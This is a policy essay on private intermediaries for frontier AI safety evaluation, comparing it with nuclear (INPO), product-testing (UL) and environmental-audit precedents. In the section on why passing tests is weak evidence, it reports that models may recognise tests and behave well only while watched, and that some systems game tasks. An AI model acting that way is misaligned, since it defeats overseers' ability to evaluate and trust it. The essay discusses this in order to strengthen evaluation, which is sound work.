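# Private intermediaries for AI safety evaluation and information sharing among developers

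## What private intermediaries do and how to judge them

In December 2026 the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (developers) still do most of the safety testing themselves. Outside organisations (evaluators) test some models too, but each developer chooses its evaluators and sets their terms. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, noted in November that developers can limit these evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. At a workshop in October 2024, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence had objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024). On 3 December 2026 the White House set dates for a partial change, in which companies will hire external auditors themselves. Six companies that had signed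 a voluntary accord agreed to do so by the end of the year, CNA (2026) reported.

An auditor that works for several of these rivals is a private intermediary, meaning a non-government body that tests, sets standards or passes safety information for firms that compete with one another. Nuclear operators, chemical companies, airlines, banks and stockbrokers have used such bodies for decades, with mixed results and usually with some backing from a regulator. AI has little such backing, and it is still unclear which jobs a private body can do for an AI model before release when no public authority backs it.

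### Four different jobs

Independent oversight of AI can mean any of four things, and a body that does one of them well may be useless at another.

Sharing information means passing reports of flaws, accidents and near-misses from one firm to the rest. It requires trust and discretion, but no power over anyone. Writing standards means deciding in general terms what a careful firm does. Evaluators have a standard for their own work, AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several of them follow voluntarily. Testing means examining a particular model, which requires access to it. Deciding on release means approving or blocking a launch, which an outside body can do only if the developer has to obey it.

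Developers still decide whether to release a model, even if an evaluator reports that it is dangerous. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle in which testing leads to fixes and more testing before the developer makes its decision.

Governments also do some testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was founded in November 2023 and is part of the science department, tests the most powerful models before release. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. The center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

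### Why rivals would want a go-between

A developer knows things about its own model that customers, insurers and competitors cannot see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a careless firm can therefore make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on precautions. An outsider whom buyers trust can tell the two apart. Rivals have another reason to want such an outsider, because an accident at one firm can hurt the others. The paper cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident as a case where one failure set back an entire industry, including safer plants.

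So each firm has a stake in its competitors' safety but also has good reason to keep its secrets from them. An example with invented numbers shows how these interests conflict.

Suppose firms A and B have each found a flaw in their own model, and each flaw probably exists in the other's model too. Receiving the rival's report raises a firm's payoff by 5, because the firm can fix the problem before it causes an accident. A firm that sends a report loses 4 by revealing something about how its model works, but gains 1 because an accident at the rival would have hurt its own business. Sending therefore lowers its payoff by 3. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

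| What the firms do | Direct exchange | Go-between strips out secrets | Go-between also trades only report for report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| A shares, B stays silent | −3, 5 | −1, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Both stay silent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In a direct exchange, B does better by staying silent whatever A does. Silence gets B 5 instead of 2 if A shares, and 0 instead of −3 if A does not. A reasons the same way, so both stay silent and get 0, although each would get 2 if both shared.

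Suppose a go-between removes from each report whatever the other firm does not need for the fix, and this halves the loss from sending, from 4 to 2, so that the net loss falls to 1. Sharing is now more attractive, but each firm still does better by keeping quiet, gaining 5 instead of 4 if the other firm shares. Confidentiality alone therefore does not solve the problem. It is solved if the go-between also gives reports only to firms that have submitted one. A firm that keeps quiet then gains nothing, while a firm that shares gains 4 if the other firm shares and loses nothing if it doesn't, because the go-between does not pass its report on.

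Outside the example, firms can easily cheat this rule. A firm can report a trivial flaw and withhold a serious one, and an intermediary that sees only what firms choose to send will not know. Rivals who deal with each other for years could in principle punish a silent firm without an intermediary, but they also can't tell whether that firm has found nothing or is hiding something. De-identification, the removal of whatever would show which firm or person a report came from, works better in an industry with hundreds of members than in one with six, where everyone can guess the source.

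An intermediary can also leak information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They think non-disclosure agreements, separated duties and on-site document rooms can contain most of that risk, as they do in other industries.

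### What a pre-deployment evaluation involves

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before the developer releases it or uses it widely inside the company. Testers typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others check for conduct nobody asked for, such as lying, or examine the company's own safety procedures. At member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, internal teams typically assess dangerous capabilities first and then the measures against them (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). Outside assessments can support either stage "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the developer.

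What an evaluator can find depends on what the developer lets it see. Charnock and colleagues sort access to the model into three grades:

- Black-box access lets the evaluator send queries and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written-out reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access opens everything, including the ability to fine-tune the model, that is, to train it further. This helps to show whether a dangerous skill is missing or only hidden behind a habit of refusing.

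Even a black-box tester learns more from a version of the model with refusals and safety filters turned off, because a filter that blocks the tester also hides what the model could do for someone who bypasses the filter.

Evaluators need to examine more than the finished model. Checkpoints, the copies developers save during training, can show when a behaviour first appeared, though an evaluator who has tested only an early checkpoint has not tested the model that the public gets. Knowing what was in the training data helps evaluators tell real skill from memorised answers. Brundage and colleagues would add staff interviews and records of how the company makes safety decisions, because harm can come from a badly run organisation as well as from a bad model. In their survey of practice up to December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user.

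Evaluators also get little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for dangerous biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model before its public release. SecureBio cut down its assessment and then got only four days. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", which is the simplest explanation for such short access.

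### Why a passed test is weak evidence

A test can show that a danger exists, but a test that finds none mostly shows that those particular testers, with the access and time they had, did not find one. That result is more reassuring when they were able to search thoroughly.

Even a clear test result can leave an evaluator unable to say how much more a model can do or how it would fare against a competent security team. The UK institute is one of the better-funded evaluators in the world. Its hardest cyberattack test, Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a fictional company, with no deliberately planted way in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK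 cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models had carried out original security research of a kind it had not seen before. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, because the testers had switched off the models' safeguards and the network had no human defenders.

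Good behaviour is harder to establish than skill. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is difficult to conclude much from results beyond the settings of the test. This is even harder with agents, which carry out long chains of actions on their own. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that, for an agent that books a flight, older methods check whether the booking exists and so miss a serious mistake made along the way. A model may also recognise the test and pass by behaving well only while it is being examined. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are now so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching.

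Evaluation results also become outdated because developers keep changing their systems, often without letting evaluators examine them again. Brundage and colleagues think a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions no longer apply.

Testing is still a good way to find faults, though it is a poor basis for a certificate. Government testers in both countries have found problems that developers then fixed before release. Mallen himself sees fairly strong evidence that current systems that game a task are not doing so for some long-term goal beyond it.

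### Public accountability and five questions

If outsiders cannot check a result themselves, they have to rely on the body that produced it, and somebody needs to be able to check that body. Public accountability is the power of a government, a court or the public to see what an intermediary does and to correct or sanction it. The narrower term "state backstop" means a public authority that can act when the private arrangement fails or a firm refuses to comply.

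Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors because governments struggle to hire the experts and keep up with the technology. But they think a purely private system is inadequate, and want governments to accredit or supervise auditors and enforce consequences for negligent or misleading audits. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that might expect to do the auditing, including Apollo Research, METR and UL Solutions. Their preference for private auditors therefore deserves slightly less weight, but their call for government oversight does not, since it would apply to organisations like their own.

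Five questions bring out how much accountability an arrangement has, whether it deals with reactors, toasters or AI models.

1. Who can compel access? The UK institute cannot. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access came back after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, recount. The American reviews are voluntary too, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

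2. Who picks and pays the tester? Taxpayers fund the UK institute, to which the government pledged another £120 million in October, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. A private evaluator has to find its money elsewhere. Even one that takes no fee from a developer may depend on it for the next invitation, which is a reason to stay agreeable.

3. What follows a bad result? The answer can be a fine, a lost licence, a higher insurance premium, a delayed launch, a quiet word with the chief executive, or nothing.

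4. Who sees the results? Developers usually engage evaluators under confidential contracts, and some can demand redaction, the removal of material from a report before publication. Public ownership is no guarantee of openness either. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, and in September the White House had still not released the testing framework that it finalised in August, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

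5. Who can correct the intermediary? Congress began asking in August why the American centre had gone quiet, and Congress controls its money. A private body may answer to a regulator, to a court, to its own members or to nobody. Where the members are the firms under examination, the correction they have in mind may be a gentler examiner.

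## Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. In December, two months after the commission reported, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit in Atlanta, though no law required them to. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO. After the 2010 oil spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and described its methods in detail.

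INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, inspects them and can order them to close. INPO has none of those powers. Its board consists of senior utility executives, and members' dues cover most of its budget of about $110 million, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which INPO wrote the part about itself. INPO bases dues on the number of plants and reactors each member owns. A utility therefore helps pay for its own examination but, unlike an AI developer, cannot choose its examiner.

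### How an evaluation works

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. In 2011, the oil spill commission described inspection teams of about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who joined for that one inspection and could not work for the company being inspected. INPO matched industry salaries so that its staff would know at least as much as the people they inspected.

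The evaluation team spent two weeks studying data the plant had sent ahead, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing up its findings and reviewing them with INPO's president. On site, the evaluators watched operators respond to simulated emergencies and, when the timing allowed, watched the real reactor start up or shut down. They looked at management and attitudes to safety as well as equipment. INPO avoided checklists because it wanted plants to do better than the legal minimum. At the end, the team presented its findings to the utility's chief executive, and the plant had to state in writing how it would address each problem.

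Each plant also gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but at a conference each year, usually in November, its president privately tells the utilities' chief executives the grade of every site. There were 26 chief executives in 2011, and any with a plant graded 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, which one former chief nuclear officer likened to winning an Academy Award. About 40 percent of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or a 4.

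INPO changed its procedure in 2021 and now alternates full reviews with smaller visits. Full reviews follow the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators and use teams of 18 to 25 people. The smaller visits use a team of four, or more if the plant is struggling. INPO still assigns a grade and holds a closing meeting with the chief executive, and it monitors each plant's data between visits.

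Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer set up by the industry, charges plants less if INPO grades them well. It covers plant damage, decontamination and lost output. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had another, equally good source of oversight. No utility had tried this, and the oil spill commission expected that if one did, NEIL's board would soon discuss cancelling its coverage. Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured. INPO's own penalties would seem mild without the insurer. Its chief executive can take a complaint to the utility's chief executive and then to its board, and if that fails, INPO can suspend the utility's membership.

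### Learning from other plants' mistakes

Between evaluations, plants send INPO reports of accidents, near-misses and equipment failures. Its analysts look for causes and trends, and pass the lessons on to all plants. In the 1980s they did this through a network called SEE-IN. Judge Buckley explained in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) that the network depended on frank comments from plant employees. INPO's event reports now come in four levels. The lower two contain guidance and reference material. INPO issues the top two in response to a bad trend across the industry, and their recommendations become standards that every plant has to meet. In 2014, for instance, INPO issued a top-level report after a rise in serious engineering events, and INPO says that engineering began to improve immediately.

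INPO removes a plant's name from the lessons it circulates, a practice also used in aviation. Members promise not to use the information for competitive advantage, and they do not exchange evaluation results, data about individual employees or power-market data. Regular visits also make it harder for plants to cheat, because INPO's own people go inside each plant and can look for what it left out.

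INPO still cannot make a plant's owner act on a warning. In March 1986, operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania mishandled the control rods, which regulate a reactor's power. Similar events had already happened at other plants, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, went to Philadelphia to complain to Peach Bottom's owner that it had not trained its operators on them.

### Peach Bottom: two years of warnings

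By then, INPO had been worried about Peach Bottom for over a year. Pate later described the history in a letter to the board of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf.

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found clear evidence that the plant was getting worse. They told the company's two top executives that managers were unwilling to confront poor work, and that managers at the plant expected head office to overrule them if they were strict. INPO returned earlier than normal, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Its evaluators had listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* compiled by TMIA, a local campaign group. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and wrote again after the executives reacted defensively. By June 1986 the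 NRC had reached much the same view. In October INPO's evaluators found enough progress to improve the grade from 5 to 4, and in November the NRC's chairman spoke privately to the chief executive.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators were sleeping on shift. It had learned this from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers had first told the company's managers, which achieved nothing, and then gone to the NRC. The oil spill commission credits INPO's warnings with prompting the shutdown, but Pate himself wrote that the engineers had blown the whistle. In interviews the company later collected, witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

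INPO had therefore identified the bad management 27 months before the shutdown but had missed its most alarming result, people sleeping on duty at night, which a scheduled visit is poorly suited to catch. Neither the grade nor the insurer, NEIL, closed the plant. According to the oil spill commission, a 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom stayed open for more than a year after it received one. Since November 1984, NEIL had required the company to give it access to INPO's evaluation reports, but Pate listed no action by NEIL in those years.

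Even after the shutdown, the company did not accept that head office was at fault, and its recovery plan mostly blamed the operators. INPO told a committee of the board in August 1987 that any improvements were unlikely to last, and the NRC's commissioners rejected the company's explanation at a public meeting in September. INPO evaluated the plant again that month and rated it 5 again. In December the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation of the sleeping operators. Pate argued that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts, and after a long telephone call the chief operating officer let one INPO manager read the files at head office.

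Pate's letter of 11 January 1988 was much harder for the company to contain. He told the board that head office had caused the problems and that nobody there had answered for them. He also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Eighteen days later Austin accepted full responsibility on behalf of senior management, although he thought the letter raised no new substantive issues. He said the company was looking for an outsider to run its nuclear operations. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs. The NRC (1988) also decided to fine the company and some of its employees.

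The timing suggests that much of INPO's power at Peach Bottom came from the NRC, although the industry came to see the case as proof that INPO had real power. INPO's private criticism had changed little in the two years when the plant was running. That criticism helped to remove executives only after the NRC had closed both reactors and the company needed the agency's approval to restart them.

### Davis-Besse and the safety record

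INPO foresaw trouble at Peach Bottom, but neither its evaluations nor NRC inspections stopped years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers there found that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. One weakness of peer review that may matter in a case like this is that visitors from similar plants may not question something they are used to at home. In 2003 INPO began special visits to look for this kind of leakage and corrosion.

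The industry's record has nevertheless improved a great deal since 1980. The oil spill commission reported in 2011 that plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than before, and that what it called collective radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level. INPO had last given a 5 in the late 1980s. INPO says the number of plants with low grades has dropped substantially since then, though it awards the grades itself. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect on the plants in 1998 and found that it had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

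It is impossible to say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every utility joined and there are no outside plants for comparison. The regulator, the NRC, also introduced a new system of plant oversight in 2000 to correct weaknesses in the old one, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) describes. NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the utilities' own safety culture, the NRC, INPO and rules that concentrate on the biggest risks in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). Utilities also had a financial reason to avoid emergency shutdowns, since recovering from even a simple one costs roughly $10 million, according to Jeff Place, an INPO executive. The absence of a second US meltdown proves little, since meltdowns were rare before INPO existed and Davis-Besse might have had a serious accident.

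### Why peer pressure worked

The best-known explanation of INPO's influence is in the political scientist Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). In a passage that the oil spill commission quotes, Rees wrote that each nuclear utility behaved like an "island unto itself" before the Three Mile Island accident. The accident showed the utilities that the public would judge them all by the worst of them, so every company had a reason to care how the others ran their plants. Devanney adds a financial reason, which is that the Price-Anderson Act limits what a plant's owner has to pay after an accident but makes the other owners contribute if the damage exceeds that plant's insurance.

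A shared interest is not enough to make anyone behave responsibly. According to Rees, INPO solved this by building a common idea of what a responsible nuclear operator does and having executives judged by people who shared it. A chief executive can dismiss a government inspector as a bureaucrat who has never run a plant, but not the fellow executives who are in the room when INPO announces the grades. Those executives also offer help, and may lend a struggling plant some of their best people.

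Rees considered the NRC essential to this peer pressure, even though it stayed in the background. INPO could be friendly because a company that ignored its peers would eventually face an agency that could close its plant. INPO and the NRC meet four times a year, and INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant. At Peach Bottom, peer pressure failed until the NRC acted, which supports Rees's view but also suggests that peer pressure is weaker than its admirers think.

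The NRC has come to rely on INPO in turn. It recognises the training programmes that INPO's accrediting board approves, and it now plans fewer inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies the reduction by the industry's strong safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's assessments were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh's predecessor, David Wright, appeared with Place at the chief executives' conference in November 2025 (Nuclear News, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, 2026). A good relationship helps the NRC and INPO share information. But the regulatory threat has helped to make INPO strong, and the NRC weakens that threat if it relies on INPO's strength to inspect less.

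### Secrecy and the public

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot look up its INPO grade. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for INPO's event reports under the Freedom of Information Act. INPO had been giving these reports to the NRC since 1982 under an agreement, according to Judge Edwards in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, an earlier ruling in the dispute. The NRC refused the request, and the group sued.

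The Act exempts confidential commercial information. Since 1974 the federal appeals court in Washington had treated information as confidential only if releasing it would probably harm the provider's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. In 1992 the full court voted seven to four to drop that test for information a firm had provided voluntarily, and to treat it as confidential if the firm did not normally make it public. INPO did not normally make the information at issue public, so the group lost.

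Buckley, writing for the majority, argued that a source will probably stop cooperating if the government betrays its confidence. The group answered that agencies and industries could now keep any information from the public by agreeing to call its submission voluntary. It alleged that this had already happened when the NRC gave up plans for much wider compulsory reporting after INPO offered to run a voluntary system instead. The majority replied that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that gives the public the most information.

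Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented. She objected that a firm could make information confidential just by withholding it for long enough, and that courts would no longer check whether secrecy served any purpose. The NRC had conceded that it could compel plants to produce the same information. The reports would also have helped the public judge how well the NRC was doing its job. In 2019 the Supreme Court moved the law further in the majority's direction when it rejected the requirement to show competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*.

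The majority had a strong practical point, since employees may well say less about their mistakes if they expect to read about them in a newspaper, but nobody established how much less. In 1991 a smaller panel of the court had asked for testimony from ordinary plant workers on this question. The full court threw out that ruling and treated the answer as common sense. The candour argument is also much stronger for event reports than for grades. A public grade would not expose the employee who admitted a mistake. It might also have made it harder for Philadelphia Electric's executives to tell outsiders in November 1987 that Peach Bottom was doing well, weeks after INPO had given the plant a 5.

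### What AI developers have in common with utilities

AI developers share some of the conditions that made INPO possible. There are few developers, an accident at one could damage them all, and they know more about their technology than any government does. They could also afford a similar organization. INPO's budget is eleven times the $10 million budget of the American government's AI testing center.

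AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, whereas most utilities in 1979 had a territory to themselves. A plant manager could show a visitor from another state how everything worked without losing a customer. Some utilities now compete in certain areas and still share safety information, which is mildly encouraging, although they had been sharing it for many years before competition arrived.

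Reactors also resemble each other more than AI systems do. American plants use a small number of known designs on fixed sites, so a lesson from one plant often applies to the next, and an evaluation can remain useful for two years. An AI developer may change its model within weeks. The oil spill commission saw a milder version of this problem in offshore drilling, where conditions vary and equipment keeps changing. The federal drilling regulator warned at the time that inspections by rivals could reveal proprietary technology. Oil companies also wanted assurances that cooperation on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

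The biggest difference is that an American AI developer needs no federal permission to release a model comparable to the licence a utility needs to run a reactor or the lease an oil company needs to drill in federal waters. The commission suggested that the government could make those leases conditional on joining a safety institute, but it has no such permission to withhold from an AI developer that refuses to take part. AI also has no equivalent of NEIL, though some people propose using insurance in a similar way.

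INPO is now finding out how well its model works on firms more like AI developers. Dozens of companies, many founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for such reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, which is backed by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, hoped to join within the year, and INPO was talking to a dozen more reactor companies. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said newcomers question anything that does not contribute directly to profit and have not seen INPO's benefits for themselves. An adviser to one of the nine, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

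## Product testing: Underwriters Laboratories and who pays the auditor

Product certifiers examine a product before it goes on sale, whereas INPO examines the companies that run reactors. This makes product certification the closest older model for testing an AI system before release. The best-known certifier is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which began in Chicago in 1894 because fire insurers did not know how dangerous electrical equipment was.

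The insurers had run into the problem at the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago. Its builders had laid miles of wiring close to flammable walls of jute and plaster, and the insurers considered refusing to cover the fair. According to Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history, they brought in William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, and went ahead with the policies partly because of his inspections. Merrill had already urged his Boston employer to test electrical equipment before it reached the public, but had been turned down. In Chicago, insurers and some manufacturers he had met at the fair agreed to back him. He started with $350 of equipment, according to Brady's *129 Years*.

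Insurers had a good reason to want honest tests, because they had to pay for fire damage. But in 1917 UL separated financially from the insurers' national association and relied on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested. The association had worried that UL's verdicts would involve it in lawsuits, and Merrill did not want outsiders to think that UL served the insurers. The change gave UL a conflict of interest, because the companies paying it wanted to pass. But UL charged them whether or not their products passed, and it refused to consult on products that had failed. Only about half of the products passed in those years. That figure comes from UL's own history, but it suggests that manufacturers could not simply buy approval.

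### How a circuit breaker gets its label

A circuit breaker cuts off the current when a circuit carries too much, before the wires get hot enough to start a fire. UL 489, UL's standard for household breakers, requires a 30-amp breaker to carry 30 amps without switching off, and to switch off within a set time at 40.5 amps and at 60 amps.

A manufacturer applies to UL and describes its product, and UL decides how many samples it needs. In 1916 the tests took a month on average and sometimes up to six months, far longer than AI evaluators usually get. UL's engineers used extreme conditions to find the point at which a product failed. A council of outside experts, many of them from insurance companies, then had to approve the engineers' findings.

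If the product passes, UL lists it, and the manufacturer can put the UL label on every unit it makes. UL has tested only samples, so the label on a particular breaker is the manufacturer's own promise that the breaker meets the standard, as the engineer Jesse Aronstein explained in *Hazardous FPE Circuit Breakers and Panels* (2004). UL checks that promise by testing more samples and sending inspectors to the factory, nowadays without warning. If the product no longer meets the standard, UL can withdraw the listing, and the manufacturer then has to stop using the label.

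### Why manufacturers need the label

No general American law requires manufacturers to have their products tested by UL. The label first became valuable because insurers used it to judge how likely a building was to burn, but building codes later mattered more. A private association publishes the National Electrical Code, a model set of wiring rules that states and cities adopt as law. Local electrical inspectors treat the UL label as evidence that equipment is suitable under the code, and Aronstein reports that they would not accept an installation without labelled equipment. Electricians would therefore have had little use for breakers that lacked the label.

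Some laws refer to UL directly. In a 2024 decision published by FindLaw, a federal court observed that "the law routinely relies on UL" and gave as examples a federal rule on certain lighting fixtures and a New Jersey rule on school bus parts. Many large retailers also want to see a certification mark before they stock an electrical product.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to use certified equipment for many purposes. Since 1988 it has run a programme that recognises private testing laboratories, including UL. A laboratory must be independent of the manufacturers whose products it tests, and OSHA can inspect it and withdraw its recognition. OSHA therefore holds the laboratories publicly accountable to some extent without testing any products itself. The programme also means UL has competitors, so a manufacturer can choose which laboratory to use.

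The label spread quickly. UL issued 50 million in 1915 and was issuing 50 million a month by 1923.

### Federal Pacific: a manufacturer that cheated

Federal Pacific Electric sold Stab-Lok household circuit breakers, which carried the UL label and were installed in millions of American homes. Reliance Electric bought the company in 1979. In June 1980, Reliance told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that oversees the safety of household goods, that many of the breakers did not fully meet UL's requirements, according to a CPSC notice (1983).

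Aronstein reports that Federal Pacific's staff, not UL's, ran both the original and follow-up tests of the breakers on the company's premises while a UL inspector watched. UL said it had not known about any cheating.

The evidence that Federal Pacific cheated is strong. In a 1982 filing reproduced in Friedman's *FPE Fraud SEC Report*, Reliance told investors that Federal Pacific had used "improper and deceptive practices" for many years to get its UL listings. Reliance was in a legal fight with the successor of Federal Pacific's previous owner at the time, so it stood to gain from this claim. But in 2002, in a class action by homeowners, a New Jersey court also found that Federal Pacific had knowingly sold breakers without testing them to the standard on their label, according to InspectAPedia's *FPE Stab Lok Summary*. ASHI's *New Jersey finds Federal Pacific (FPE) Guilty of Consumer Fraud*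 (2005) describes the ruling as a finding that the company cheated in its tests to get UL's approval.

Many of the breakers also failed UL's tests. A laboratory working for the Commission tested 122 double-pole breakers, the kind that feeds a clothes dryer, by overloading one side at a time. At 135 percent of the rated current, 51 percent failed to switch off. Government tests had identified twice the rated current as the point where wiring in an insulated wall could start a fire. At that level, only 1 percent of the breakers failed at first, but 10 percent failed after the testers had flipped each switch 500 times.

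The dispute was about how dangerous this was. Reliance argued that the breakers worked at most overloads unless someone had abused them, and that the overloads that failed to trip them in realistic use were too small to overheat household wiring. The Commission said it had too little data to accept or refute this. Finding out would have cost several million dollars, and the Commission's whole budget that year was $34 million, so it closed the investigation in March 1983. In 2011 it added a note to the old announcement explaining that it had never decided whether the breakers were safe.

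Aronstein's later tests count against Reliance's explanation. By 2007 he had collected electrical panels from ordinary use in 28 homes, and 14 of their 120 double-pole breakers did not switch off at any current he tried. The owners had chosen to replace those panels, so the failure rate in other homes may be lower. It is also hard to know how many fires the breakers made worse, because investigators look for what started a fire and seldom establish whether a breaker should have stopped it.

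Reliance reportedly said that UL withdrew its listing from almost the whole product line. This could stop new sales but did nothing about the breakers already installed. The breakers were never recalled in the United States, and a 2005 settlement gave the homeowners in the New Jersey case $500 for each panel, according to InspectAPedia's *Status of FPE Stab-Lok equipment & FPE History*. UL eventually ran its own tests but had not published the results by 2007.

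The case shows that having an inspector present may help little when the manufacturer controls the test. AI evaluators who review a developer's own test results are in a similar position. An evaluator that runs its own tests is better placed, but it still has to trust that the developer has given it the same model the public will get.

### Gujarat: what happens when someone else pays

Federal Pacific was also UL's paying customer, but one case cannot show whether the money made UL less watchful. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence. Since 1996, a scheme ordered by the state's High Court has required certain highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times to measure its pollution and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

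As safeguards, the scheme let the regulator revoke an auditor's certificate for a false report and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) says that auditors and plants described prices as low as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, for a report. Plants that disclosed a price paid an average of 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, auditors were probably making up some of the readings.

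The researchers worked with the regulator and took all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. They chose about half at random and changed the rules for them in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, which covered the cost of proper measurements and left a small profit.
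- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per plant, and the rest got 40,000 or 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants still under the old rules. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what the colleges found.

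| Out of every 100 readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85 | 67 |
| Within the legal limit, according to the back-check | 56 | 62 |
| Difference | 29 | 5 |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not end them. Dishonest auditors tended to report readings just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. For airborne particles, 73 percent of auditors' readings under the old rules were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. Under the new rules, the auditors' share fell to 39 percent, still above the back-checks' 14 percent.

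Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They had the same staff and equipment for both groups of plants but different incentives to report truthfully, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore cannot be due only to better auditors joining the experiment.

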